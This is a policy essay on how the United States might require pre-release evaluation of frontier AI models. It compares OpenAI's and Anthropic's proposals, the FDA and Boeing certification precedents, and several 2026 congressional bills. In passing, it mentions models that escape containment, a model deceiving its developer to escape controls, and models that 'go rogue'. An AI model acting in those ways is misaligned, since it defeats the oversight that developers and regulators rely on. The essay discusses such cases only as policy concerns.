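OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on 2 June, the day the President signed the order. It proposes that the most capable models undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI has the staff and equipment. CAISI would recommend changes but would not "approve or block deployments". The developer would make the final decision and would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

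OpenAI argues that new duties should be added no faster than the money and staff to carry them out. It also wants a statutory deadline for evaluations. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model "without penalty". Congress would override state laws on the same risks. A company in OpenAI's position would gain a good deal from this, since it would keep control of its releases and have one set of rules to follow. Publicity would be the main pressure on a developer that ignored a bad result. The blueprint's one firmer sanction is that federal agencies could not use frontier systems that nobody had evaluated.

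The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observed that such a requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The Atlantic Council counted about 18 frontier models in eight months, or about 27 a year. If each review occupied one CAISI team for four weeks, a single team could finish 13 a year, and developers could release the other 14 models untested. Two teams could test 26, but only if the models arrived at even intervals. Rivals often release models within days of each other, and a developer wanting to avoid review could submit its model when it knew the teams were busy.

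Under the opposite default, a model would stay off the market until the reviewers finished, so a small agency's backlog could delay releases for everyone. As a compromise, a drafter could allow the agency one short extension if it published its reasons. Trusted partners could use the model during the extension, and the developer could release it afterward.

Sexton (2026) argues in *Check Before Launch* that a model that fails its review should stay off the market. His standard is the question "Is this model safe to release?", and any decision to block a release would have a time limit and be reversible where possible. He says the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. Medicines and nuclear plants support his case, but cars do not, because American car makers certify their own vehicles and the regulator tests samples and orders recalls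 afterwards.

Sexton suggests two possible reviewers. The first, CAISI, could easily use classified information, but the White House could pressure it. The second is an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private company that the government licenses to check developers' models and practices. IVOs might work faster and be harder for politicians to influence, but developers would pay them, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, replies in statements collected by Capitol Releases that the verifiers would compete and be "accountable for real-world outcomes". Their accountability would depend on whether an IVO lost its licence or paid damages when a model it had approved caused harm.

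Anthropic has argued for aviation-style testing, with a power to block dangerous models. But it circulated a draft bill to lawmakers, leaked in October, that would make this power hard to use. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model. The court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or to the model's evaluators. It would have to weigh how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public, but the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model available. Outside evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them.

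Hashim, who favours strong regulation, thought the draft was weaker than the main House bill at the time, but he praised its provisions on security and on models that escape containment. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft's wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

A company that lost its best products for 18 days without a hearing has good reason to want a judge involved. But if Commerce needed a court's approval first, a contested case could take weeks, and a dangerous model would stay in use throughout. A rule could instead let Commerce suspend a model at once, with the suspension lapsing unless Commerce justified it to a court within, say, seven days. The court would weigh the harm on both sides. A developer would lose at most a week to a mistaken order, and officials could still act on the evening they received a warning.

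### Faster drug approval and its price

Drug regulation has already tried most of these terms. Under a 1938 law, an application to sell a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acted, much as OpenAI proposes for models. In the early 1960s, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, off the American market. To do so, she had to keep declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required the FDA to approve a new drug before it could be sold.

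Approval then became slow. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for reviewers, and in return the agency accepted targets for review times. It now aims to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months of accepting them and on urgent ones within six. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001.

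The effect on safety is less clear. According to the same auditors' figures, about 3.1% of the drugs the FDA approved in the eight years before the fees were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with about 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. But within the second period, the rate rose from about 1.6% for drugs approved from 1993 to 1996 to about 5.3% for those approved from 1997 to 2000. Withdrawals are rare enough that a few bad drugs can change these percentages a lot.

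In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the two months before a review deadline had about five times the odds of a later safety withdrawal, compared with drugs approved at other times. The plausible range was very wide, from 1.3 to 28 times, and FDA officials disputed the data. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review, and so reach the deadline more often. Still, this is the pattern one would expect if reviewers hurried at the end, and it suggests that hiring more reviewers is a safer way to save time than tightening the deadline.

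Fees could work for AI. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year for CAISI, which would be about $3.7 million for each of 27 models. Drug companies pay more than $4 million for a full application. But with roughly five frontier developers, each would supply about a fifth of the agency's income, and the agency might hesitate to offend a company it relied on for so much of its funding. A general levy, fixed in advance and payable whatever the result, would reduce that influence.

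The drug timetable would not suit AI. According to METR's trend, the length of tasks the best models can manage grows about sevenfold in ten months, so a model would be badly out of date by the time it was approved. Drug reviewers also work mainly from years of trials that the maker has already run on patients, whereas evaluators of a new model have no comparable body of evidence and must produce much of what they need themselves. Developers also alter their models after release, while an approved drug keeps the same formula.

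### What happened when Boeing certified its own work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. For Boeing's 737 MAX, it first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

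While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing changed an automatic flight-control system so that it could push the aircraft's nose down by moving part of the tail up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. Key FAA staff did not know about the change. A faulty sensor could trigger the system. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. After the first, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more over its lifetime without a repair, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one. After the second, the FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months, and in 2020 Congress tightened the agency's supervision of employees who approve their own company's work.

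American airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major crash, largely in aircraft that makers had helped to certify, so delegation alone does not explain the MAX disaster. The MAX went wrong when its maker changed a dangerous part and the regulator still relied on its understanding of the earlier version. An AI model can also change after review if its developer gives it new training or tools. OpenAI's blueprint would set thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. A drafter could also require developers to report every change to a safeguard, even those below the threshold.

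Boeing's case is also evidence against letting evaluators certify themselves, as Anthropic's draft would. The FAA at least chose which tasks to delegate and could take them back. Hashim reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects self-certified auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits".

AI differs from aviation in ways that make private checking riskier. Investigators can recover a crashed aircraft's flight recorders and usually find the cause, while a hospital that loses its records to hackers may never learn which model they used. Engineers can also estimate how often aircraft parts will fail, but nobody can estimate an AI safeguard's failure rate in the same way, because attackers study the safeguard and change their methods until something works.

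### The bills before Congress

None of the main federal proposals had become law by 4 December 2026. The oldest is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. On 23 July, they introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act. Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The AI Security and Innovation Act went through the House science committee's amendment stage in late June.

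The other two are newer. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It is still a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.

The table relies mainly on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) for the first three bills and on Transformer's earlier reporting for the other two.

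| Bill | Approval needed before release? | Who tests | Time limits | Funding for CAISI | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No, but the government can block a dangerous model | IVOs | In the July text, IVOs report imminent danger within 72 hours | No figure reported | Leaves stronger state laws in force |
| MONITOR Act | Yes | IVOs | None reported | No figure reported | Leaves stronger state laws in force |
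| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them | Government evaluators inside the companies | Most measures start after 18 months | No figure reported | Leaves stronger state laws in force |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | No | CAISI, by agreement with developers | None reported | $20 million | None reported |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | No, but developers need a licensed auditor | IVOs | None reported | $100 million | Overrides state laws on frontier development for three years |

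The AI Security and Innovation Act would change the least. It would write CAISI's current work into law, making the office harder to abolish, and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. It would not require anyone to act on CAISI's findings.

The Great American AI Act would require developers to hire auditors but not to follow their advice. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft counts some events as incidents even if they have not yet caused harm, which would help officials learn from near misses. But unlike the state laws, it leaves out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls.

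Schiff's bill comes closest to a conventional licence, and Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake. A licence would meet Ball's objection only if the statute also set a standard, a deadline and an appeal. Without those, the present uncertainty would remain and have legal force.

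The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before public release, so testing would cover powerful models that developers keep for their own staff. CAISI could set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require human oversight of AI research, so it could in effect ban fully automated AI development. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

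The bill's timetable is its weakest part. Most of the rules would apply only after 18 months. On METR's trend, that is five doublings, so the best models could by then manage tasks 32 times as long. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but for over a year the government would lack the new testing system for deciding when to use them. Congress could shorten that gap by starting the evaluations first, with CAISI's existing staff and agreements, and adding the standards later.

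Opinion on whether federal law should override state law changed quickly. The strongest objections to the June draft were about this override. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written", because it would override too many state laws. The Foundation for American Innovation explained that the July version of FRONTIER still overrode new state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. By December, none of the three leading bills overrode stronger state laws.

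Developers have a fair argument for a single national rule, since filling out different reporting forms for three states adds work without making anyone safer. But if Congress cancels the state rules on the day a federal law passes and the federal duties start 18 months later, there may be no binding rules during those months. Congress could avoid this gap by ending each state duty only when its federal replacement takes effect.

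Other lawmakers are still negotiating. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. In October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a "kill switch" for models that go rogue.

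Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, but they will still need the President's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. The three leading bills have only one Republican backer among them, who supports the SAFE AI Act.
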